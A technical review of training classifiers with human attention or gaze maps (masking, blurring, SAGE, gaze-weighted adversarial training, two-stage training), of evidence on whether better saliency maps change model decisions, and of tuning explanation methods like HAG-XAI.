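Using human attention to guide training without an explanation loss makes it harder for a network to meet the training objective by changing only its saliency map. But developers need a way to remove part of an image without introducing a new clue the network could use.

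### Training on masked images

The simplest approach makes two altered copies of each training image. One keeps only the region that people marked, and the other keeps everything else. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, use one objective for each copy:

sufficiency loss = −log p(y | only the marked region)

uncertainty loss = Σ (1/C) × log[ (1/C) / p(k | marked region removed) ]

Here y is the correct class, C is the number of classes, and the sum runs over all classes k. The sufficiency loss is the usual prediction loss, applied to the marked region alone. The uncertainty loss is zero when the model gives every class the same probability, and grows as the model becomes more confident. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty loss of 0.51.

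Both objectives need only the model's output for an altered image and a way to adjust the model, so they apply to any trainable classifier. The sufficiency objective amounts to adding labeled images to the training set, so even a random forest, which has no gradients, can use it. A closed model can too, if the vendor lets customers train it further on their own images.

Each objective penalises an error that the other allows. With the sufficiency objective alone, a classifier can learn to predict "duck" when either a duck or water is present, so it also finds ducks in empty ponds. The uncertainty objective penalises this error, but on its own it allows a classifier to require both the duck and the water, and so to miss a duck on a lawn.

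Ying and colleagues tested the objectives separately on a model that answers questions about artificial scenes, where a program can identify the objects that matter to each answer. The test questions had a different mix of answers from the training questions. Accuracy was 36.8% with ordinary training, 38.3% with the uncertainty objective and 40.9% with the sufficiency objective. Hiding random objects instead of irrelevant ones gave 39.1%, so more than half of the sufficiency objective's gain did not depend on identifying the relevant objects.

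As a side effect, the uncertainty objective also reduced accuracy when the model was given only the relevant objects, from 48.8% after ordinary training to 10.8%. The model had probably learned to lose confidence whenever anything was missing. The best result, 43.8%, came from combining both objectives with two explanation losses. The same combination reached only 33.3% with random marks, so the content of the marks did matter in this case.

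### Filling the gap

An earlier experiment shows how much the results depend on what replaces the removed part of an image. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg trained a CNN on nine broad ImageNet classes for *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021). Some altered copies of the training images kept the object and shuffled the background pixels. Others replaced the object with background painted in by a generative model, and for these the loss penalised the network if it still predicted the original class. The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary test photographs and on photographs with each object on a background from another class.

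| Training | Ordinary photographs | Misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 82.0 | 47.5 |
| Gradient penalty outside the object | 82.5 | 48.5 |
| Background shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 |
| Object painted over | 80.5 | 50.0 |
| Both alterations | 81.2 | 54.2 |

Shuffling the background gave the larger gain in accuracy, but painting over the object reduced the network's reliance on backgrounds more. Chang and colleagues measured this reliance by how much a misleading background raised the probability of its own class. The rise was 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with the objects painted over. Shuffling also adds new pictures of each object, which probably explains why it helped on ordinary photographs too.

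Filling the hole with repeated tiles of background lowered accuracy on misleading backgrounds to 45.9%, below that of ordinary training. The hole's outline can also reveal the class, since a grey patch shaped like a bird is still recognizable as one. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues removed a rectangle around the object, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) covers the object with a circle.

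The target for the second copy is less settled. Chang and colleagues found that training for equal class probabilities, as the uncertainty objective does, worked poorly against misleading backgrounds, and that penalising only the original class worked better.

### Blurring instead of cutting

A hard mask has sharp edges, which a network may mistake for features. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, blurred the less important regions instead. They worked on detecting fake irises, such as printed photographs or patterned contact lenses held up to an eye scanner. About five people marked each image, and the strength of the blur at each point was

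σ = σ_max × (1 − ρ)⁴

where ρ is the share of annotators who marked that point. With a maximum of 16, an unmarked area gets a blur of 16, while an area that half of the annotators marked gets a blur of just 1.

Only 765 images had usable marks. Boyd and colleagues found that networks trained on the blurred versions recognised unfamiliar kinds of fake better than networks trained on the same images without blur. But the same group later reported in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) that training with an explanation loss called CYBORG gave higher accuracy than blurring on three CNNs. One likely problem with blurring is that the network trains on blurred images but has to classify sharp ones.

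### SAGE

Crum and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, keep the sharp images in training and use blur to show the network which changes should matter. The name stands for saliency-guided contrastive embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents an image, taken here from just before the final layer. Training has four steps:

1. Make three blurred copies of each image. The first blurs the regions that people did not mark, the second blurs the marked regions, and the third blurs everything.
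2. Run all four versions through the network and record their outputs and embeddings.
3. Penalise differences between the output for the sharp image and the output for the first copy, since both contain the marked evidence. Do the same for the second and third copies, which both lack it.
4. Apply a triplet loss, which pulls the sharp image's embedding towards that of the first copy and pushes it away from that of the second.

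With z for the sharp image's embedding, z₁, z₂ and z₃ for those of the copies, and d for the distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

max(0, d(z, z₁) − d(z, z₂) + d(z, z₃))

If the distances are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30, the loss is 0.15. A mirror-image loss starts from the fully blurred copy and pulls it towards the second copy. The total loss gives equal weight to the ordinary classification loss and the sum of these penalties.

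The last distance is a margin that adapts to how strongly blur affects the network. If the unmarked regions have no influence, then z₁ equals z and z₂ equals z₃, and the loss is zero. But the loss is also zero if blur has no effect anywhere, because all three distances are then zero. A network can therefore reach zero loss by ignoring fine detail in the whole image. The blur averages over only 7 by 7 pixels, so the colour of a pond would survive it and could remain a shortcut.

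Crum and Czajka measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Each cell shows the average score over five runs, first with ordinary training and then with SAGE.

| Network | Fake irises | Generated faces | Abnormal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.878, 0.945 | 0.474, 0.587 | 0.832, 0.850 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.881, 0.920 | 0.508, 0.584 | 0.829, 0.847 |
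| EfficientNet-b7 | 0.883, 0.913 | 0.465, 0.468 | 0.817, 0.841 |
| Swin-T | 0.678, 0.722 | 0.472, 0.422 | 0.810, 0.847 |

SAGE improved 11 of the 12 scores, while the older blurring method lowered 11 of them. The gains on irises and X-rays appeared in all three CNNs and in the one transformer, Swin-T. This is reasonable evidence that SAGE works across architectures, although Swin-T remained far behind on irises, which Crum and Czajka attribute to the small amount of training data. On DenseNet-121, CYBORG did slightly better than SAGE on X-rays (0.852) and clearly better on faces (0.617). The gap on faces may arise because image generators can leave traces in fine detail outside the regions people mark, and SAGE trains the network to ignore them.

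A control with reversed maps shows how much the human data contributed. When Crum and Czajka trained ResNet50 using SAGE with the unmarked regions treated as important, its score on irises fell from 0.945 to 0.906. They take the drop as evidence that the method works by guidance and not merely by reducing overfitting. But ordinary training scored 0.878, so roughly two-fifths of SAGE's gain remained with the reversed maps. On faces, nearly all of the gain remained. On X-rays, the score fell from 0.850 to 0.836, almost back to the level of ordinary training. CYBORG's scores barely changed with reversed maps on any of the three tasks, so SAGE at least makes more use of what people marked than CYBORG does.

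### Adversarial training weighted by gaze

A network can also learn to ignore the pixels people ignored if it is trained against adversarial changes to them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proposed using human marks to define which changes to an image a model should withstand. They argue that explanation losses have to smooth the whole model strongly to make its maps match the human marks, which lowers performance, and that training for robustness needs less smoothing. In their tests, combining robustness training with an older explanation loss worked best.

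Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, showed how such training shapes the saliency map. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss L with respect to the pixels, and let δ be a small change to the image. To first order,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

Suppose the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε. The worst change moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient, which adds ε|gᵢ| per pixel:

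worst loss ≈ L(x) + ε Σ |gᵢ|

If two pixels have gradients of 3 and −1 and each can change by at most 0.1, the worst change is +0.1 and −0.1, which raises the loss by 0.4. Training on the worst image is therefore approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the total size of the gradient map.

The same reasoning works for other limits on the adversary. If some norm of δ must stay below ε, the added loss is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value of Σ δᵢgᵢ over all changes δ of norm 1. When the norm is the largest single change, the dual norm is the sum of absolute gradients, as above. A developer can thus choose the penalty on the saliency map by choosing the limit on the adversary.

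To bring in gaze, Gong and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a cost. Each pixel has a weight wᵢ, which is low where people looked and high elsewhere. The adversary maximises

Σ [ δᵢgᵢ − δᵢ² / (4εwᵢ) ]

so changes are expensive where people looked and cheap elsewhere. Setting the derivative to zero gives δᵢ = 2εwᵢgᵢ, and substituting this back gives an added loss of

ε Σ wᵢgᵢ²

This is nearly the penalty of Ross and colleagues, except that it uses graded weights from gaze where they marked pixels as irrelevant. To first order, the method is an explanation loss in another form, but it needs no second derivatives. The program computes the gradient once to find the change, then trains on the altered image in the usual way. When Gong and colleagues added gradient penalties directly to the loss in a separate experiment, the maps stayed unstructured, which they attribute to the difficulty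 of optimising such a loss.

Positive weights only shrink gradients in unimportant places. Gong and colleagues also wanted larger gradients in important places, so in practice they gave negative weights to pixels with more than half of the maximum gaze. At those pixels, the change makes the image easier to classify, so it is no longer the worst change and the derivation no longer applies.

In a network trained on photographs of birds with recorded gaze, the overlap between the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency and the 5% with the most gaze rose steadily with ε, from 33.4% with ordinary training to 42.6% at ε = 1 and 50.6% at ε = 5. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 66.7% and then to 65.0%. The training indirectly shapes the gradient map, so the higher overlap is evidence of plausibility only. Adversarial training without gaze can also bring gradient maps closer to human maps, so a comparison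 with ordinary training does not separate the effect of gaze from the effect of adversarial training.

Changing only the background does not guarantee success either. Chang and colleagues also trained on attacks confined to the area outside the object, and accuracy on misleading backgrounds was 47.9%, about the same as with ordinary training. A pond still looks like a pond after small changes to its pixels, so learning to resist those changes does not teach a network to stop relying on the water.

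### Separating the two lessons

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) reject a joint loss on answers and saliency maps because saliency maps are unreliable indicators of what a model uses, and because the two parts of the loss can push a parameter in opposite directions. If one part would change it by 0.8 and the other by −0.7, it moves by only 0.1, and the network learns slowly or settles on a poor solution.

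Their procedure alternates between the two goals. It divides a CNN into convolutional layers, which extract features, and a final classifier, and inserts a linear "mapping layer" between them. Each training cycle has two stages:

1. Update the whole network on the correct answers, as usual.
2. Run the marked region alone through the convolutional layers, then run the full image through the convolutional layers and the mapping layer. Adjust only the mapping layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region.

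The mapping layer thus learns to filter out features that are absent from the marked region, and the second stage cannot change the feature extractor. This stage works on features and needs no label, whereas the sufficiency objective corrects the model's answer for a masked image.

Tao and Shokri targeted very small datasets. In one test, networks had to distinguish indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, two species that look alike except for their beaks. The human data was a small square on the beak. With 60 training photographs, average accuracy was 68.4% with labels only, 74.9% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 86.0% with their own two-stage method. To check whether networks had learned the intended rule, Tao and Shokri trained other networks to tell whether a triangle points up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. After 50 training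 images, accuracy on the pentagons was 71.3% with labels only and 83.3% with their method.

The second objection to joint losses, that the two goals conflict, seems to hold in some tasks but not in others. When Tao and Shokri kept the mapping layer but optimised both goals together, accuracy on the birds dropped from 86.0% to 77.2%. With 50 triangles, however, joint training was slightly more accurate, at 84.8% against 83.9%.

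They also argue that marks are worth their price. At the rates they cite, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box 3.6 cents. In a task with drawings of foxes and cats, 50 labeled and marked images cost $2.40 and gave 75.0% accuracy, while reaching about the same accuracy with labels alone took 500 images and cost $6.00. The advantage disappears at higher accuracy, since reaching about 84% would cost $14.40 with 300 marked images but $12.00 with 1,000 labeled ones. Marks are therefore worth buying mainly when more images are unavailable, as with rare diseases.

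All these networks were binary classifiers with only two or three convolutional layers. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a model to use only the right reasons.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Human data | Assumption about the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked inputs | Outputs and further training | An outline or box | The object can stand alone, and its removal leaves no trace |
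| SAGE | Outputs, embeddings and parameters | A graded map of marks or gaze | Blur removes the misleading evidence |
| Gaze-weighted adversarial training | Gradients for pixels and parameters | A graded map of gaze | Small changes where people did not look should not matter |
| Two-stage training | Parameters, and an added layer | A small region that gives the answer | The marked region is enough to decide |

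Masking inputs requires the least access to the model, and two-stage training requires the most because the developer has to rebuild part of the network. The methods rank differently by the human data they need. A rough box is enough for masking, but for two-stage training, a box around the whole bird would not identify the beak as the part that matters. SAGE and gaze-weighted training can use uncertain or partial agreement between people, which a box does not record.

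Gaze-weighted training is the only one of the four methods that never has to separate an object from its surroundings, but its small changes also do the least to stop a model from relying on a strong shortcut. The other three work only if the misleading evidence lies outside the marked region. A colour cast over the whole photograph, one of the shortcuts that Dembinsky and colleagues built into their test images, also tints the object, so no mask removes it. Masking also trains the model to ignore any evidence that people use but leave unmarked, and some images, such as a healthy chest X-ray, may have no region to keep.

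## Does a closer match change how the model decides?

Training on human attention maps is meant to make a model base its answers on the evidence people use. Several teams have tested this by measuring both the model's explanation maps and its behaviour, which often changed by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions.

### A gradient map that misses the background

Suppose a classifier's score for "duck" depends only on b, the amount of water in the background, from 0 to 1:

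score = sigmoid(20b − 10)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The gradient with respect to b is 20 × score × (1 − score).

| Water (b) | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 |

For a duck on a pond, b is 1 and the gradient is about 0.0009, so a gradient map shows almost nothing on the water. But removing the water lowers the score from 0.99995 to 0.00005. If the training photographs show either a full pond or no water, a penalty on this gradient is close to zero for all of them, so it does little to change the classifier.

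Adding a small term for the bird gives the classifier a map that looks right. The score becomes 0.99 × sigmoid(20b − 10) + 0.01 × bird, where "bird" is 1 if the picture contains a duck. On the pond, the gradient is 0.01 for the bird and 0.0009 for the water, so the bird gets 92% of the map. But removing the bird lowers the score by only 0.01, while removing the water lowers it by 0.99. Rescaling each map before the comparison, as the neural harmonizer does, would not reveal that the score depends mostly on the water, because the bird's gradient is already larger.

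The quantity that the loss differentiates also matters. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the summed log probabilities, which is about −20 for the first classifier at b = 1, so their penalty would be large. But a deeper network can produce almost the same scores at b = 0 and b = 1 with a much smaller penalty. If it first computes h = sigmoid(20b − 10) and then the score sigmoid(20h − 10), the squared gradient at b = 1 falls from about 400 to 0.0003.

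Heo and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network. They fitted a small network to points with two features, one of them irrelevant, and penalised the gradient for the irrelevant one. The gradient was close to zero at every training point, but the boundary between the classes still curved with the irrelevant feature. A strong penalty on the size of all parameters straightened the boundary, but such a penalty also weakens the network's response to useful features. For a simpler family of models, they proved that the output can still vary with an irrelevant feature even when the gradient for that feature is exactly zero at every training point, unless the model is very smooth.

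### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues tested how often this gap between map and behaviour appears in practice. They pasted pictures of ten classes of clothing onto photographs at random sizes, angles and positions. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background associated with the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, compared with 10% by chance. One test set had the same correlation as the training images, and a second had randomly assigned shortcuts. They trained a CNN (ResNet18) from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT pretrained on ImageNet.

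They compared four objectives. The sufficiency objective trained the network on the object alone, and the uncertainty objective trained it on the image with the object covered. The other two acted on the gradient map. "Invariance" penalised the share of the map outside the object, and "alignment" penalised a low cosine similarity between the map and the object's outline, filled in evenly. If an object covers four pixels and the map puts all its weight on one of them, the invariance penalty is zero but the cosine similarity is only 0.5. Alignment therefore rewards a map that covers the whole object, even if the network needs only part of it, such as a sleeve.

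Without any of these objectives, stronger shortcuts raised accuracy on the first test set and lowered it on the second, so the networks did use the shortcuts. On average, the two losses on the map moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the object but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. For each objective, Dembinsky and colleagues reported results for the weight λ that did best on the random-shortcut test. This inflates the results for every objective, so the small gain from the map losses is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

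Training on the object alone helped mostly with the squares and the strongly correlated backgrounds. It helped less with the tint, which colours the object too. With a tint, a location map also cannot separate good evidence from bad, because a network that uses the tint in the shirt's own pixels can have a map that lies entirely on the shirt. The ViT showed the same general pattern, but its accuracy started higher, which left less room for improvement.

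#### Six explanation methods

Dembinsky and colleagues trained on plain gradient maps but examined the networks with six methods. The maps moved towards the object most clearly for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The gains carried over only weakly and inconsistently to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

In the duck example, occlusion would give the water 0.99 and the bird 0.01, whatever the gradients were. If training had really shifted the network's dependence to the clothing, the methods that measure dependence by changing the image should have shown the shift too. Coarse superpixels and sampling noise could hide a small shift, but probably not one as large as the gradient maps suggested.

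A more direct test used some images showing only the clothing on a plain background and others showing only the shortcut. Training on the clothing alone gave the clearest shift towards the clothing. Some of this shift may come from familiarity, because those training images had the same plain background as the clothing-only test images. The accuracy gain with random shortcuts is cleaner evidence, because those images had complete backgrounds.

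#### Lower measured faithfulness

The networks that behaved better did not reliably get more faithful explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels from most to least important according to each map, then in the reverse order, and recorded at each step whether the network still predicted the same class. The faithfulness score adds up the differences between the two orders, giving much more weight to the early steps. For ResNet18, training on the object alone often lowered this score. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, this training lowered the score for all six explanation methods, even though the network relied more on the clothing and was more accurate with random shortcuts.

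Combining all four objectives gave a similar result on the strongest coloured-square shortcut. Accuracy rose, the network depended less on the square, and the maps moved onto the clothing, but measured faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had. The original network's map could be highly faithful because it marked the square.

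Another possible cause is that the trained networks tolerate missing pixels better. If the test removes a third of the image at a time, the first two steps have weights of 1 and 0.30. When the prediction survives both steps in the reverse order but fails at the first step with the important pixels removed first, the score is 1.30. If it instead fails only at the second step, the score is 0.30, even if the map ranks the pixels just as well. Familiarity with the plain filling probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because replacing it with noise led to the same general conclusions. Guided training raised the faithfulness score more often for the ViT than for ResNet18.

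### Gradient penalties that changed behaviour

Other experiments found larger effects from losses on the map. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which applies to the gradient at the training image itself, with a stricter one. The stricter version penalises the largest gradient it can find while the irrelevant pixels vary within a set limit. For the first duck classifier, the largest gradient within a limit of 0.1 would be only 0.007, but a limit of 0.5 would reach the steep part of the curve, where the gradient is 5, so the method needs a fairly large limit. Finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations, one of which searches for it step by step as an adversarial attack would.

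The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on the group of test examples where it did worst, such as harmless skin lesions photographed without a coloured patch. A "decoy" is a shortcut the researchers added. The results in the last column come from the step-by-step search.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Largest nearby gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a decoy | 22.4 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
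| Skin images with a decoy | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| Film reviews with a decoy | 0.1 | 64.7 | 83.0 |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 79.2 |

Even the plain gradient penalty changed how these models decided, since it raised accuracy on the worst group, and a model could not have done that by changing its map alone. The plain penalty's results varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points on the film reviews and the leaves, so the advantage of the stricter penalty is uncertain there.

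These gains may be so much larger than those on the clothing images for at least two reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues rescaled each map before applying the loss, so the loss depended only on the map's proportions, whereas Ross and colleagues penalise the absolute size of the gradient outside the object. The decoys also misled ordinary models much more, which left more to correct, while the averages for the clothing images include weak shortcuts that needed little correction. Running both kinds of loss on the same images would help separate these explanations.

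### Better maps without better diagnoses

Saliency maps and accuracy are less closely linked in real X-rays than in artificial images. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) first trained networks to tell pictures of one cross from pictures of two. The position of a small box indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. Networks whose maps shifted from the box to the crosses did better on the test.

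They then built two medical tasks with a similar reversal. In the first, 90% of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one collection of X-rays, and 90% of those in the test came from the other. In the second, pneumonia was associated with one direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in training and with the opposite direction in the test. The table gives the probability that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, followed by the overlap between its gradient map and the marked region. All the networks were ResNet-18s.

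| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the region shuffled | 0.77, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.07 |
| Internal responses matched | 0.73, 0.62 | 0.68, 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57, 0.38 | 0.21, 0.11 |

The third method penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the full image and to the image with its background shuffled. GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it outside the region. On the heart task, both methods improved the ranking and the map. Shuffling the background gave the best average ranking, but the overlap fell slightly. On pneumonia, GradMask had the best map but ranked patients no better than chance. The network with the best ranking had a slightly worse map than the one trained on labels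 alone.

The overlaps for pneumonia are all low, so small differences between them mean little. The region for the heart task was only a large circle that excluded the edges of the image, a poor stand-in for a doctor's attention. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and severe shifts. Still, the result is evidence against using a map to predict how a network will perform on new patients.

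One likely reason is that the shortcut was no longer confined to areas outside the marked region. A different scanner or beam direction can change the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a network can learn the shortcut from the lungs too. The masks could also reduce performance when there was no shortcut to correct. Matching the internal responses lowered the ranking score from 0.76 to 0.60 when pneumonia and beam direction were uncorrelated.

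### Maps of the wrong regions

An explanation loss can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the human maps. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this for HINT, the ranking loss for models that answer questions about pictures, and for SCR, a related method that penalises a model when unimportant regions affect the correct answer more than important ones do. They repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, so that the loss favoured irrelevant regions, and again with random scores. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions whose usual answers differ from those in training.

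| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn for each pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The content of the human maps made no detectable difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues think the extra loss helped by disrupting what the model had memorised. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%, and a model that relies less on which answers were typical in training does better on a test where the typical answers have changed. On a dataset where they had not changed, HINT lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model trained with a loss that used no maps, and instead pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% accuracy on the test where the typical answers had changed.

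The human maps had some effect on the models' maps. With human scores, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than with reversed or random scores, but this small improvement in the maps did not increase accuracy.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) argues that such tests are unfair to the methods. The models work from stored descriptions of image regions, and these descriptions often lack the object that the question is about. If a question is about bananas and the program that produced the descriptions missed the bananas, no ranking of regions can direct the model to them. When Reich and Schultz corrected the test conditions, the methods could be much more effective.

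The content of human maps did matter for the combination of four objectives that Ying and colleagues tested. Replacing the human maps with random ones removed the combination's gain on two collections of photographs and on the artificial scenes. With human maps, the combination also raised accuracy on ordinary test questions, from 71.4% to 72.8% for the artificial scenes, so the model had not merely forgotten the usual answers. Used alone, alignment with human maps raised accuracy on questions with a changed mix of answers from 36.8% to 41.6%, more than any of the other three objectives did.

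This result is much better for alignment than the one on clothing images. The models of Ying and colleagues assign importance to whole objects instead of single pixels, which may give a steadier signal. Their shortcut was also mainly in the wording of the question, so a loss on the image did not have to separate useful parts from misleading parts that looked similar.

### Agreement, faithfulness and correct answers

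Even so, higher agreement with people does not explain the whole gain in accuracy. On the artificial scenes, the rank correlation between the models' maps and the human maps was 0.29 after ordinary training, which used no human maps, and 0.37 with the alignment loss. The models trained with all four objectives were the most accurate, but their correlation was only 0.23.

Ying and colleagues then used erasure tests to group 4 million individual predictions by how faithful their explanations were. Among those with the most faithful explanations, predictions were correct about 90% of the time when the explanation matched the human map best and about 12.5% of the time when it matched worst. Among those with the least faithful explanations, agreement with the human map had essentially no relationship with correctness. Across whole models, without this grouping, average agreement correlated only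 weakly with accuracy (0.14).

This result fits the duck example, where a map that puts 92% of its weight on the bird is reassuring only if the score depends on the bird. But the result is a correlation, so it does not show that raising agreement makes answers correct. An easy question with one obvious object could produce both a good map and a correct answer.

Results on text are similarly mixed. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained the attention weights of an LSTM on words people marked as the reason for an answer. In one task, based mainly on news, the model judged the attitude of one party in a sentence towards another. In the other, it judged whether one thing was good or bad for another, as in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on attitudes and from 80.4% to 88.7% on good and bad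 effects.

They measured faithfulness by finding the word whose removal most lowered the model's confidence and noting its rank by attention weight. On the second task, that word's average rank for correct predictions improved from about 8 to 2, so the attention weights became both more plausible and more faithful. On the attitude task, crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 35% of comparisons and the untrained in 18%, with the rest ties. But the most influential word ranked 17th on average, and 69% of the attention fell on words ranked above it, compared with about 50% for random attention. The model was more accurate and its trained attention was plausible, but that attention still did not identify what the model depended on.

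Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marked passages caused the difference. Annotators marked fewer than two words on average in the second task and more than four in the first. A phrase such as "dissatisfaction over" contains a word that the model can ignore, but the loss trains it to attend equally to both. Marking only the necessary words may therefore give a training target that a faithful map can match. Accuracy does not reliably improve in text either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes earlier results as mixed, including a 2024 study in which eye-tracking data mostly did not improve models that work out what a pronoun refers to.

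### Tests for a changed decision

The most direct test uses new examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as ducks on lawns and empty ponds. Researchers should report accuracy for each group, since an average can hide a loss in one of them. In the skin-lesion data, many harmless lesions appear beside a coloured patch, and an ordinary network treats the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. When Heo and colleagues added a gradient penalty, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, so the network may have depended less on the patch. But it also missed more cancers, with accuracy on them falling from 79.6% to 63.2%.

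A second test changes only the shortcut in a picture and compares the outputs before and after training. The first duck classifier would fail because its score drops sharply when the water is removed. The replacement for the shortcut needs to look natural and should differ from any filling used in training. Otherwise, the model may pass because it has learned to handle that filling.

Tests on masked versions of ordinary pictures cannot replace testing on new examples. Ying and colleagues checked whether such tests predicted which models would do well on questions with a changed mix of answers. Accuracy on ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.86 with performance on the changed questions, compared with 0.33 for accuracy on the relevant objects alone and 0.16 for stability when irrelevant objects changed. Adding the masked tests to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. A masked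 test can still reveal a particular dependence, but a good score on it is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

If people can state the rule they want a model to learn, researchers can also test the model on new objects that follow the rule. Tao and Shokri did this with the pentagons they cut from triangles. After 50 training images, a network trained with the gradient penalty classified 59.6% of the pentagons correctly, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on labels alone, so the penalty had not taught the intended rule. They also trained networks to tell drawn foxes from cats by head shape, then removed the bodies from the test drawings. After 50 training images, accuracy was 58.7% with labels alone, 61.6% with the gradient penalty and 77.2% with their two-stage method.

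Tao and Shokri also measured how often separately trained networks agreed with one another. On the foxes and cats, pairs trained on labels gave the same answer 56% of the time, and pairs trained with the two-stage method did so 93% of the time. Tao and Shokri take this consistency as a sign that the networks had probably learned the same reason. This evidence is useful only alongside the other tests, because networks that all rely on the same shortcut would also agree.

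Researchers can credit an improvement to the human data only if they repeat the training with the same loss but the wrong maps. Random maps test whether any disturbance would have helped, and maps from other pictures also control for people's tendency to look at the centre. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because they think a model that really uses the picture should not lose much of it. That is too strict when the training data contain a shortcut, because a model that stops using the shortcut should lose some accuracy on data where it still works, as Dembinsky and colleagues observed. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret if researchers also check which pictures the model now gets wrong. If it has stopped using the shortcut, most of the new errors should be on pictures where the object is hard to recognise and the shortcut used to supply the answer.

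## What is gained by adjusting only the explanation?

Agreement with people can also rise without any change to the model, as with the redrawn map of the duck classifier. The developer changes how the explanation method turns the model's internal numbers into a map, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. If the original method summarised those numbers badly, a map closer to human attention could be more faithful to the model, but if it summarised them well, the change may hide what the model does.

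### Fitting an explanation method to gaze

In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tuned an explanation method on eye-tracking data without changing the models. They call the tuned method HAG-XAI.

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. Grad-CAM suits detectors poorly because it averages the gradient over each feature map, losing the information about where the gradient was high. In street scenes, its maps highlighted many areas unrelated to the detected objects. The team therefore dropped the averaging and multiplied the gradient at each cell by the activation (the filter's response) there. They call this FullGrad-CAM. A variant, FullGrad-CAM++, also discards negative gradients.

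HAG-XAI builds on this with parts that training can adjust:

1. For each detected object, compute the activation and the gradient at every cell of every feature map.
2. Rescale the gradients, with one number for positive values and another for negative values. Do the same for the activations, with two numbers of their own.
3. Blur the gradients.
4. Multiply gradients by activations cell by cell, add the results over all feature maps and set negative totals to zero.
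5. Divide each object's map by its total, so that a distant car counts as much as a nearby bus. People searching a scene look at small objects more than large ones.
6. Add up the objects' maps and blur the sum.

The rescaling function is

r(v) = a × max(v, 0) + b × min(v, 0)

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 removes negative values, while setting a = 1 and b = −1 makes them positive. There are eight parameters, two for each of the two rescalings and a width and a strength for each of the two blurs. Training chooses the values that minimise the sum of two terms, 1 minus the correlation with the human maps and the mean squared difference from them. The procedure for image classifiers is the same but omits step 5.

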